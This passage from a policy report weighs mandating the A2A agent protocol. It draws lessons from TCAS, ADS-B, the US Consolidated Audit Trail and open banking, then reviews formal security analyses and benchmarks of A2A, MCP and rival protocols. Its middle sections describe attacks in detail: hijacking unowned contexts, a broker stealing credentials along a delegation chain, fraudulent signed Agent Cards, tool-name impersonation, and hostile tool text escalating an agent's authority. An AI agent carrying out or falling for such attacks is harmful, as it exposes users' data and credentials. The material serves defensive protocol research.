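Each crew was following its own training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. DHL's manual drew on FAA guidance, which told pilots to obey TCAS. German investigators found that the rules from international regulators, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The mandate had standardized the machines but left it unclear which instruction took priority. Agents that share a protocol could have the same problem. If a hotel's agent proposes one date and a travel agency's agent requires another, the traveller's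 agent needs a rule for which of them has authority over the booking.

The controller also could not see the advisories the two TCAS units had coordinated. According to FlightGlobal, the 21 recommendations in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, include sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens and requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. Under current FAA guidance, pilots should follow the TCAS advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

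### Thirteen years to a full repair

The standard also had a flaw. TCAS version 7.0 could reverse its advice if one crew didn't comply, so in principle it could have changed the DHL crew's instruction to a climb once the Russian jet kept descending. But it wouldn't reverse while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, even if both were descending.

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) reports that simulations had predicted this problem in 2000. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu after one crew followed a controller's instructions and the other followed TCAS. Five years of monitoring found eight more cases in Europe, in which only chance prevented a collision.

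Engineers proposed a correction in 2004, according to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test it. The new standard, version 7.1, came out in 2008. European rules required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all the aircraft they covered from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Using data from before the correction, EUROCONTROL had estimated that the reversal flaw and one other would together cause a collision in Europe every three years. It later revised this to one every seven and a half years, still about ten times the tolerable rate for equipment faults.

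The other flaw was in the wording of an instruction. An early version of TCAS told pilots to "reduce climb", which some misheard as an order to climb. Version 7.0 replaced this with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", but some pilots adjusted it the wrong way. Investigators found 15 such cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 now tells pilots to "level off", which sometimes requires a bigger change than the situation needs but is less likely to be misunderstood. Engineers needed two revisions to find safe wording for one instruction, even with a short, closed list of messages and trained listeners, whereas most of what agents send each other under A2A is free text from strangers.

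Aircraft with version 7.1 can still coordinate with aircraft that have older versions, so airlines didn't all have to upgrade on the same day. The United States still permits older versions in much of its airspace. This compatibility made the upgrade easier to introduce but also let the flawed logic stay in service.

Since March 2025, European rules have also allowed a choice of logic, so airlines can use either TCAS II or ACAS Xa, a newer system that looks up the best action in a precomputed table. The two systems coordinate with each other. In European tests, ACAS Xa cut the remaining collision risk by a further 16% to 24%, and by about 47% when one pilot ignored the advice, although TCAS II did better in some encounters at lower altitudes. Airlines may take years to adopt ACAS Xa, and in April 2025 EUROCONTROL wasn't sure when manufacturers would have it ready. But the rule shows that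 a government can require machines to coordinate in one way while letting them make decisions differently.

### Signals without authentication

TCAS has no way to authenticate the radio signals it receives. On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced an advisory about two flaws in the standard. An attacker could use one to make false aircraft appear on a cockpit display and possibly trigger TCAS advisories, and could use the other to switch those advisories off by posing as a ground station.

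CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* lists upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X as a remedy for the second flaw, but lists no mitigation for the first. CISA knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely outside a laboratory. But both flaws are in the standard itself, and at least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II.

Applying the lesson of Überlingen makes false signals more dangerous. EUROCONTROL tells pilots to follow advisories even though they can't tell in the moment whether one is false. That is sensible while nearly all advisories are genuine, but someone who could forge a convincing signal could move an aircraft. A regulator who required agents to obey certain messages would create a similar risk unless the agents could verify who had sent them.

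Interference can happen without malice. In March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, about aircraft that weren't there. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing anti-drone equipment nearby on a frequency that TCAS uses.

A second aviation mandate covers Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B works out its position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it along with its identity, altitude and speed. The United States has required this in most busy airspace since January 2020, and Europe introduced its own requirement later that year. ADS-B gives controllers more frequent updates than radar and covers places that radar can't reach. During an FAA trial in Alaska in the early 2000s, the accident rate fell by 47% among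 aircraft with the new equipment. Those aircraft had also received terrain maps and weather information, however, so the drop can't be attributed to ADS-B alone.

ADS-B broadcasts are neither encrypted nor signed. Anyone with a cheap receiver can follow a flight, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can fake one. Adding signatures would mean changing equipment on aircraft around the world and managing keys across many countries. Regulators have instead relied on checking the broadcasts against other evidence. Controllers can compare them with radar, and ACAS Xa sends its own queries to confirm a reported position. An agent could similarly confirm a surprising request through a second channel, but this helps only if the same attacker doesn't control both channels.

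The United States also allows two incompatible radio links for ADS-B, one of them mainly for small aircraft at lower altitudes. Ground stations receive reports on one link and rebroadcast them on the other. Aircraft on different links must be within range of a ground station to receive each other's reports.

### One audit trail for many markets

Some mandates standardize the records that machines keep, not how the machines deal with each other. The largest of these covers US share trading. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. Regulators wanted to know who had sold what, and in what order, but trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues. The venues' records differed in format and detail, their clocks didn't match, and investigators had no common way to identify a customer who used several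 brokers. The two federal market regulators published their full account nearly five months later.

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers must report each time an order for listed shares or options is received, changed, transferred, cancelled or executed. Reports are due by 8 a.m. the next day. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds, so that investigators can put events in order.

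Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which fills 400, and the broker then sends the remaining 600 to a private venue. Each firm reports its own part, and identifiers let the central system join the reports into one history. The order's path resembles a delegation chain, in which each agent sees only the steps just before and after its own. Each customer also has a code that lets regulators recognise the same person at different brokers.

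Brokers and exchanges can still use several message formats to trade with each other, and they convert their records into a common reporting format afterwards. A government could likewise require a uniform audit trail for agents while A2A and its rivals continue to compete. The conversion adds cost and opportunities for error, but a flaw in the reporting format wouldn't give an attacker a way into every agent.

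SEC staff used the audit trail to study the surge in the shares of the video game retailer GameStop in January 2021. They could count the accounts trading the stock across brokers, and the number rose from fewer than 10,000 a day at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 at the peak. Enforcement staff have also used the data to look for front-running, which means trading ahead of a client's large order. Yet the GameStop report took about nine months, longer than the one on the 2010 crash. The two inquiries covered different questions, so how long they took doesn't measure the value of the data, but people still have to interpret records that are collected in one place.

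The audit trail also leaves out futures, which fall under a different regulator, even though regulators traced much of the 2010 crash to a large sale of stock index futures. An audit rule for agents could leave a similar gap if it covered messages between agents but not the tools they use through MCP.

### The price of a central record

The project ran late and over budget. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the customer database wasn't fully in place until 2024. The planners originally estimated that the central system would cost at most about $55 million a year to run. By 2025 the budget was roughly $250 million, partly because trading produced far more data than they had expected. Reporting firms bear most of the expense. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole industry would spend $1.7 billion a year.

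A database of nearly every investor's trades is also an attractive target because it could reveal personal finances and the strategies of large funds. Thousands of officials at the SEC and the exchanges can have access to it. Concern grew in 2017, when the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings. In response, the SEC allowed firms in 2020 to replace Social Security numbers with a coded identifier, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American investors. Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

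In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the audit trail, which let the exchanges pass all of the cost on to brokers. The system was still operating at the start of 2026, but it contained fewer personal details, and the SEC was reviewing its scope, cost and funding. The system has made investigations across markets easier. It is much harder to establish whether it has prevented any crashes or fraud, because the markets introduced other safeguards after 2010, including automatic pauses in trading when a share price moves too far.

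### Open banking in Britain and the EU

Banking offers a comparison between one required standard and several voluntary ones. Budgeting apps used to collect customers' bank passwords and log in as them, which gave the apps full access to the accounts. The EU's second payment services directive (PSD2) required banks to let authorised companies read account data or start payments with the customer's consent. The directive took effect in January 2018, and detailed security rules followed in September 2019. PSD2 didn't prescribe one technical interface, so groups of banks in different countries wrote their own.

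Britain, then an EU member, also applied the directive, but its competition authority went further by ordering the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to adopt a common interface standard and pay for a body to write and maintain it. That body also ran a directory of authorised companies, tested the banks' systems and published data on their performance.

More than a million people and businesses in Britain were using open banking by early 2020, and more than ten million by mid-2024. But five years after the launch, only six of the nine banks had met all of the mandate's requirements. In the EU, companies that wanted to reach many banks had to work with different interfaces of uneven quality, and many paid intermediaries to connect them. These intermediaries acted as gateways, with the same risk of a shared flaw.

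When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2023, it found problems with the interfaces but decided against imposing a single standard. Banks had already spent money on their own interfaces, and a few common designs had come to cover much of the market. The Commission instead proposed stricter performance requirements for the interfaces.

The British system probably made it easier to build a service that worked with all the big banks. But the standard came with funding, testing, a directory and a regulator watching nine named companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the standard itself. The comparison is also between one country with a concentrated banking industry and a group of more than two dozen countries.

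The comparison is even weaker evidence about safety. User numbers measure adoption, and a service can grow quickly while being easy to defraud. Comparing fraud rates wouldn't show which approach is safer either, because the countries also differ in how people pay, which scams are common and who has to refund victims. The clearest security improvement was that customers no longer had to hand over their passwords, and the directive made that possible without requiring one standard.

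Britain's departure from the EU also showed that an identity system can fail even when the message format hasn't changed. Companies had been identifying themselves to banks with certificates issued under EU rules. British companies were due to lose those certificates at the end of 2020, so the UK regulator had to let them use other certificates to keep their services running.

### GOSIP: the wrong protocol

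In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often couldn't communicate, and governments expected a family of international standards called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI, to solve the problem. In 1988, the US government adopted some of these standards as the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. From August 1990, federal agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new networks or made major upgrades.

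The main alternative to OSI was TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the Internet. They already worked and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. OSI had the support of governments and large manufacturers, but its products arrived late, cost more and didn't always work with each other. GOSIP, the government's OSI requirement, covered what agencies bought, not what they used, so an agency could buy OSI software to satisfy the rule and still run its network on TCP/IP. Agencies could also apply for waivers. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement and let agencies choose other protocols, including TCP/IP.

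GOSIP did limited damage because agencies could avoid it. A stricter rule might have kept them on poorly tested software and cut them off from the network that everyone else was joining. Still, choosing OSI was defensible at the time. A National Research Council committee had recommended in 1985 that the Defense Department move towards it, and some designs from the same standards effort lasted, including X.509, the format used for website certificates. The government's mistake was to commit to a whole family of protocols before enough people had used them.

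The Defense Department had succeeded with an earlier mandate, which required every computer on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Some sites missed the date and needed months to catch up, but the change lasted. Researchers had been testing the protocols between different networks since the 1970s, and the department controlled the network, so it could cut off anyone who didn't comply. Neither condition holds for agents, because no single body runs the network they use and A2A's first stable version is less than nine months old.

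## Formal analysis of agent protocol specifications

Regulators can use formal analysis to learn where a protocol is weak without waiting for years of use. Researchers turn the specification into a precise model and search it, usually by computer, for sequences of steps that end in harm. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this for version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification in *A2ABREAK*. They set aside coding mistakes and broken encryption, and looked for harm that remains possible when everybody follows the rules.

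### The compliant adversary

Protocol analysts often assume an attacker who controls the network and can intercept, alter and replay messages. Lotfi and colleagues instead assumed a compliant adversary, who logs in properly and may run the client, the remote agent or an agent in the middle of a delegation chain. The thieves who used SS7 to redirect codes sent by German banks were this kind of attacker.

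The model assumes that every party does everything the specification requires or recommends and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. A sequence of steps counts as a vulnerability only if the protocol allows each step, the outcome breaks a security goal stated in the specification, and no mandatory, recommended or optional rule prevents it, so each finding identifies a missing rule.

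To build the formal model, a language model read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences containing words such as "must", "should" and "may". It extracted 929 statements, which the researchers' software checked against the original text. Only 283 described a change from one state to another, and the software used these to build a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. After duplicates were merged, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions, running from fetching the Agent Card to the end of a task. A language model then searched the map for suspicious routes, such as a sensitive step with no permission check, and a further pass tried to refute each candidate.

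Five searches produced 17 distinct candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected four because an existing rule would have stopped the attack, and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15).

| Stage | Missing protection | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills an agent claims | Secrecy, integrity |
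| Discovery | Gap in the rules on which signing keys to trust | Secrecy |
| First message | Contexts have no owner | Secrecy, integrity |
| Task under way | Live updates can leak data after access is revoked | Secrecy |
| Task under way | Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check | Integrity |
| Task under way | Conditions can change between a check and the action it allows | Secrecy, integrity |
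| Task under way | Nobody verifies the address for notifications | Secrecy, availability |
| Task paused | An authorisation can grow beyond its original scope | Secrecy, integrity |
| Task paused | Identity is lost along a delegation chain | Secrecy |
| Task paused | Agents can delegate in a circle and wait for each other | Availability |
| Task paused | A paused task has no time limit | Availability |

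The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of real flaws that a search finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A precision of 73.3% gives an F1 score of 84.6% only if recall is 100%. The recall calculation must therefore count only flaws that the search found, so it doesn't measure how many others A2A contains. The model may also be incomplete, because the same method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions on 14 older protocols with known state machines.

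When Lotfi and colleagues simply gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine, and all nine broke some rule. Stronger models have come out since, so this comparison may not hold for long.

One full run of the analysis cost about $41 in model fees, and each confirmed finding took a person at most about 15 minutes to check. An earlier project on mobile phone standards needed about 2,800 hours of expert labelling. A regulator could afford to repeat the analysis on every new version of the standard before making it binding, but an attacker could also afford to run it.

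### Contexts without owners

A2A protects tasks fairly well. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to running A2A, a server must limit each caller to the tasks it is authorised to see, so knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task. A2A has no such rule for contexts, which group tasks into one conversation. A client may start a new task in an existing context by giving the context's identifier, and the specification doesn't require the server to check whose context it is.

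Suppose another customer of the Lisbon hotel gets hold of the traveller's context identifier, perhaps from a leaked log. He logs in under his own name, opens a task in her context and asks for a summary of the booking. If the hotel's agent uses the context to look up the earlier conversation, its answer may include her dates and passport details. He could also write that the guest wants to cancel, and the agent might consider this when she next gets in touch. A random identifier is hard to guess, but one that contains the user's identity, like those Schifter's team used internally, may be easier.

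Under the proposed fix, the server records who created each context and refuses everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with Alloy, a tool that checks all small cases of a model for violations of a stated property. With A2A's existing protections in the model, Alloy found a case in which a client entered a context it didn't own. With the ownership rule added, it found no violation.

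A2A's developers already knew about this problem. In March 2026, the user amit-raut proposed an ownership check for the official Python library in a code change titled *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. A project contributor replied that the protocol doesn't tie a context to one user and that the authorisation model is "entirely up to the agent developer". In April, a project member added that the library stores nothing by context. It passes the context identifier and the logged-in user's identity to the developer's own code, which can do the check.

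This division of labour is reasonable for a library, but it relies on every developer noticing that a check is needed. The same project member had just corrected "a few bad patterns" in A2A's own sample code, so the need for a check seems easy to miss. Lotfi and colleagues later told the maintainers about their two most severe findings, the context flaw and the loss of identity described below, and proposed repairs. A2A's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them to change the specification.

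### Identity lost along a delegation chain

A2A establishes identity one connection at a time. If the traveller's agent sends a request through a travel agency's agent and then a broker's agent to the hotel's agent, the hotel's agent can identify only the broker as the caller.

This matters most when a task pauses for authorisation. The hotel's agent might need access to the traveller's loyalty account, so it sets the task to "authorisation required". The broker passes the request to the agency, which passes it to the traveller. To her, the request appears to come from the agency. It doesn't have to identify which agent needs access or how many others are in between, and the company that runs the loyalty scheme can't tell either. If her credential is then passed back along the chain, a dishonest broker can keep a copy and use it again.

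The working group advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, but as Lotfi and colleagues point out, the traveller can't follow this advice because the request doesn't identify that agent. A2A has a task state for when an agent needs authority it doesn't have, but the state doesn't include information about who is asking. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that makes identity software for agents, therefore goes too far in stating that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what happens in this situation.

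Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain, and a provenance rule that each request for authorisation must carry it. The credential should work only for one named recipient and only when used by the agent it was issued to, which would make a stolen copy useless to the broker. They modelled this in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a series of steps, and ran a program that explores the possible sequences of steps. The program found a sequence that broke the provenance rule under A2A's current protections, and found none once the model included the token.

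A second team reached a related result by a different method. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, defined a property called delegation monotonicity, which means that passing on authority never increases it. If C(A) is the set of things agent A was originally allowed to do, and D(A, B) is the set it allows agent B to do, then

D(A, B) ⊆ C(A)

must hold for every pair of agents. A traveller's agent with permission to spend €180 a night could not give the agency permission to spend €500. A2A has no rule that enforces this, and no standard field in which to state the limit. The signed token would help with half of the problem, since it shows who passed the task on, but each agent would also need to know how much authority came with it.

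A draft at the IETF, the Internet standards body, proposes a similar repair. It would attach a short-lived signed token to A2A calls to carry the user's identity and the context of the request through the whole chain. The existing framework for such tokens covers calls within a trusted domain, such as one company's own services. A chain from a traveller through an agency to a hotel crosses several domains, so its members would also have to agree on whose signatures to accept.

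### Skills that nobody has checked

A signature on an Agent Card shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do what the card advertises. A fraudster could publish a properly signed card for an agent that handles visa applications, receive a passport scan, copy it and return a made-up confirmation. Every message would be valid, and any later agent that relied on the confirmation would pass on the error.

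The proposed repair would have an independent body examine an agent and sign a statement linking the skill to that agent for a limited period. Clients would have to check the statement before handing over a sensitive task. They would take the examiner's key from their own list of trusted bodies rather than from an address on the card, since a dishonest agent could supply its own key. Alloy again found a counterexample without the new rule, but found none after the rule was added.

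This repair is less promising than the other two. The statement doesn't cover how an agent behaves afterwards, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent could pass the examination and then cheat. Examiners would also need to agree on what they were certifying. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a skill on an Agent Card consists of names, tags and examples with no defined meaning, so nobody has settled what an agent offering "room booking" promises to do. A few widely trusted examiners would also become targets, as a central signing authority for Agent Cards would.

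### Which gaps a mandate could close

A law that made all of A2A's recommendations and options mandatory would leave the eleven gaps open, because Lotfi and colleagues assumed that those safeguards were already in use. It would still stop other attacks, such as altering an Agent Card in transit to a client that doesn't check signatures. But closing the eleven gaps requires rules that version 1.0.0 doesn't contain.

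If the maintainers wrote those rules, every agent that adopted the corrected version would benefit, and a mandate could make adoption universal. How much a mandate would add depends on the repair. The hotel can already assign owners to its contexts on its own. A delegation token works only if each agent in the chain passes it on, and one agent that drops it breaks the record for all the agents after it. No company gains much by going first, the same problem that kept telephone operators from authenticating SS7 messages. A mandate would help most with this kind of repair, provided the maintainers corrected the specification first.

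Most of the visible fixes so far have been made in libraries. The Python library now ties each task to an owner. Version 1.1.0 of the Java library lets operators control which user can access which task, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026). Neither change gives contexts an owner, and neither helps companies that write their own software instead of using these libraries.

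Extensions are another route, which Lotfi and colleagues suggest for both the delegation token and the skill statements. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official example extensions to A2A, including one for traceability, and finds that none addresses governance. Developers can adopt an extension without breaking older software, but it protects people only if agents refuse to deal with partners that lack it, since a dishonest broker can leave it out. A mandate would therefore have to name the extension and require agents to refuse partners without it.

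### Whether the alternatives have the same gaps

If A2A's competitors had quite different weaknesses, keeping several protocols in use would limit the damage from each weakness. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other designs, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). In Agora, agents negotiate a communication format by exchanging documents that describe it. ANP gives each agent an identifier that the agent can cryptographically prove it owns, without a central login provider.

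The comparison covers twelve risks over the life of an agent, from joining the network through normal operation to software updates. These are five of them:

| Risk | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation on joining | No strict identity check | Login systems limit misuse | Agents declare their own identity | Cryptographic proof of identity |
| Data leaking during use | Tools can see the whole context | Leak limited to what an agent sends | Negotiation reveals metadata | Leak limited to one layer |
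| Flooding with requests | Damage stays on one server | Coordination can stop | Work slows down | Messages are delayed |
| Old credentials after an update | No forced withdrawal | Renewal possible but not required | Old roles persist | Some may stay valid |
| Return to an older, flawed version | Nothing prevents it | No automatic protection | Agents may accept old documents | Protection is optional |

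ANP did best on identity, while A2A was the most exposed to flooding. All four protocols provided incomplete protection after an update. None was low-risk in every respect, even at the joining stage.

Anbiaee and colleagues scored risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3. They based the ratings on their reading of the protocol designs because few incidents had been recorded. The assessment appeared in February 2026, a month before A2A 1.0. Its treatment of Agent Cards as unsigned is now out of date, since version 1.0 specifies how to sign and verify them.

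One risk was tested directly, though only for MCP, by giving a client two payment tools with the same name, one legitimate and one run by an attacker. When the client took the first tool on its list, it chose the attacker's in all 100 trials where that tool came first and in none where the legitimate tool came first. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it picked the attacker's tool in 52 of 100 trials. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they don't indicate how often real products would make the mistake, but they do confirm that nothing in MCP itself ties a tool's name to its provider.

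In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five protocols more systematically: MCP, A2A, ANP, IBM's former Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editing software. They modelled each in TLA+, checked it against up to eleven security properties, then repeated many of the resulting attacks on real libraries.

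The five protocols failed 35 checks and passed 10, and another 10 didn't apply or weren't tested. All five failed on four properties, which account for 20 of the 35 failures: complete audit records, withdrawal of credentials, explicit consent and safe behaviour after an error. The protocols differed more on message format, sessions and identity, where A2A and ANP passed and MCP failed. A failure often means only that a specification doesn't address something the researchers think it should. They use the term "violation" only when software breaks a stated requirement.

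In terms of the earlier variance model, the correlation ρ between these protocols seems to be high for missing rules about authority and records, and lower for the mechanics of messages and login. Keeping A2A and its rivals side by side, or switching from A2A to one of the others, would therefore give little protection against the kind of gap that Lotfi and colleagues found in delegation. The overlap isn't complete, however. For example, A2A passed the check on "capability attestation", even though Lotfi and colleagues list unverified skills as a flaw. In Zheng and Zhang's earlier work, this check concerned whether an agent's claims are securely tied to that agent, which is a weaker requirement than the claims being true.

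None of these studies covers AIP, the Chinese protocol family, so they can't tell a government whether it has the same gaps.

### Joining two protocols

Zheng and colleagues also modelled eight combinations in which one protocol's output feeds into another exchange. Of the 43 security properties that should have survived the connection, 30 failed. In one case, hostile text from an MCP tool reaches the software that links MCP to A2A, and that software then gives a downstream A2A agent more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's log records the full sequence of events, because the link lies outside both.

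This is evidence against relying on gateways, but it supports a single agent-to-agent protocol less than the total suggests. The combination of MCP and A2A failed seven of nine checks, and an A2A mandate would not remove it because agents would still need tools. A mandate would remove the links between A2A and rival protocols. The link with ANP failed three of four checks, and the link with the Agent Communication Protocol failed three of five. However, linking one A2A network to another also failed two of four. There were too few checks, and they differed too much, to establish that using one protocol throughout is safer.

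No protocol in the study makes anyone responsible for the security of the link. A regulator could assign that duty to whoever runs the gateway, with or without a common protocol.

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that the field is fragmented, with each protocol analysed in isolation, and that this prevents rigorous analysis of whole systems. A single standard would reduce the number of combinations to examine. At $41 a run, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to analysing several specifications, but analysts still have to build a separate model for each way of connecting them.

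### What a model leaves out

A model can show that a harmful sequence is possible but not how often it will happen, as Zheng and colleagues caution about their own results. Many hotels, for example, may already check who owns a context, since A2A doesn't forbid it. The researchers' searches also stopped after 12 operations and used only a few agents, so a property that held in the model could still fail in a larger system. And a check covers only the properties that someone specified, as with the WPA2 proofs.

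The biggest omission in formal analyses of agent protocols is the meaning of free text. *μACP* (2026) describes a small protocol that was designed for formal proofs from the start and has four kinds of message (ping, tell, ask and observe). Its designers used TLA+ to check that agents never exceed their resource limits and that messages eventually arrive. To make the check feasible, they left out the contents of the messages, so it would not distinguish an instruction to steal a passport number from a request for a room.

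Zheng and colleagues marked external text as untrusted and traced where it could go. This method can reveal a route from a hostile web page to a sensitive action, but it can't predict whether a particular model will follow instructions on the page.

MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but when Zheng and colleagues sent five hostile texts through the official library, all five came out unchanged. Researchers can test whether libraries follow a specification, as *MCPGuard* (2026) does for MCP. Such a test could catch a library with no filter, but it couldn't show that a filter was good enough, because no specification defines which sentences are safe for a language model to read. That depends on the model and the task, and researchers have to measure it by experiment.

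## Experiments on coordination and on tracing failures

Supporters of a common protocol expect it to help agents coordinate and investigators trace failures. Researchers have run experiments on both, but most of these experiments compare one protocol with another. Very few compare a single standard for everyone with a mix of several.

### The same tasks over four protocols

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on the same tasks over A2A, ANP, Agora and IBM's former Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Every agent ran the same model with the same prompts on a single server, and only the software that carried the messages changed.

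The researchers ran four tests. In the document test, a planner set up a team of two to eight agents to answer questions that required several steps of reading, and a language model graded their work. In the queue test, a coordinator handed 1,000 short questions to four workers. In the failure test, eight agents in a ring each held part of the information and passed questions along until one found an answer. Every two minutes the researchers killed three of the agents, and those three began reconnecting two seconds later.

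| Result | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tasks completed, on average | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Quality of document work, out of 5 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Average time per question in the queue | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Answers found before agents were killed | 14.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Answers found after they returned | 14.6% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 12.1% |
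| Time to recover | 8.00 s | 8.05 s | 8.00 s | 8.00 s |

The fourth test covered security. Two AI doctors discussed medical cases while the researchers tried attacks such as eavesdropping and presenting invalid certificates. ANP and Agora had all five of the protections tested, and A2A and ACP lacked two of them.

No protocol was best on every measure, but A2A was first or roughly tied for first on all of them except security. A regulator could close much of the security gap with configuration rules. Agora did well on security partly because the researchers gave it strict encryption settings, and version 1.0 of A2A, which is newer than the version they tested, requires encryption in live systems.

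The other gaps are hard to interpret. Du and colleagues give only averages for the document test, so chance may explain some of the difference. In the failure test, agents found answers to only about one question in seven even before any agents were shut down. The researchers treat this figure as a sign of whether messages still get through, not of how well the agents do their work. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how agents recovered. According to the main text, each protocol used its own method of retrying and reconnecting, but according to an appendix, the researchers turned those methods off and used a common one. If the appendix is right, the protocols' own retry features can't explain why A2A held up best.

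In the queue test with four workers, the average question took over three seconds longer with Agora than with A2A, although Agora's software took only about 4 milliseconds to encode and decode a message. The researchers attribute the delay to the extra work of choosing and checking a routine for each request. That work could be inherent in Agora's design or specific to the one library they tested.

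### Choosing a protocol for each part of a task

If the best protocol depends on the task, mandating one protocol would make some tasks harder. Du and colleagues explored this with ProtocolRouter, a program that picks a protocol for each part of a job and translates between the protocols.

On the document test, the mixture completed an average of 9.90 tasks, compared with 9.29 for A2A alone, with about the same quality. The router's most common plan combined Agora and ACP, the two protocols that had completed the fewest tasks on their own. They may complement each other, but this is hard to confirm without a measure of chance variation.

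ProtocolRouter also recovered faster in the failure test, taking 6.55 seconds against A2A's 8.00, which the paper presents as one of its main gains. But the router had picked A2A for that test, so mixing protocols can't explain the improvement. Some other part of the set-up made an 18% difference, and something similar could explain other differences in the study.

Translating each message took about 0.8 milliseconds, so a job would need around a thousand translated messages to lose a second. The bigger drawback is in security, because a gateway can't pass on a protection that the next protocol lacks. For example, ANP encrypts a message from sender to recipient, but that protection ends when a gateway hands the message to an A2A agent.

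### Protocol or library?

The software that implements a protocol can matter as much as the protocol itself. *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from the industry body Ecma International. It tested two A2A libraries, one of them official.

On a step that involved almost no work, NLIP took 7 milliseconds on one machine, the official A2A library took 69, and the other A2A library took 31. The official library spent most of that time setting up the connection, which includes fetching the Agent Card. When the researchers let it reuse connections, it was as fast as NLIP on their fastest machine. A whole job that included calls to a language model took 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 859 with the official A2A library and 781 with the other, a difference few users would notice.

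ProtocolBench used one library for each protocol, so it can't distinguish a slow protocol from a slow library. Mandating the protocol that performed best in a benchmark wouldn't guarantee the same performance, because companies could use a worse library.

Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, measured only the first contact between two agents that had not communicated before. On a simulated connection where a message and its reply took 50 milliseconds, A2A was ready to send a task after 61 milliseconds. Older versions of MCP took 230 milliseconds because they required three rounds of messages, while A2A required one. The July 2026 version of MCP requires two rounds, or none when a client reconnects with saved details.

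He also gave an A2A client an Agent Card that listed a nonexistent protocol version, 99.0.0. The client accepted the card and completed its task. A2A leaves the version check to each later request, so two agents with incompatible versions could complete the introduction before either detected the mismatch. MCP checks versions at the start, and A2A would need a similar check if a mandate required agents to refuse outdated partners.

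Some comparisons are less informative about protocols than they seem. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) found in 450 runs that MCP was faster on simple questions (9 seconds versus 20) and A2A was faster on complex ones (45 seconds versus 52). But the MCP version used a single agent and the A2A version used a coordinator with four specialists, so the result mostly shows when dividing up the work saves time.

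There is better evidence that agents benefit from an agreed format. In a game from *MASBench* (2026), adding a message protocol made agents' messages much shorter and more uniform. The agents scored best when they had a protocol, a memory and a way of choosing whom to write to. But any format that a team agrees on might give this benefit, including one that no other team uses.

These experiments do not measure the main coordination benefit of a mandate, which is that agents from different companies would be able to interact. In each ordinary run, all the agents used the same protocol. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to place agents from many companies in two markets, one with a single protocol and one with several protocols and gateways, and count the tasks that fail in each.

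### Agora: agreeing on a format as needed

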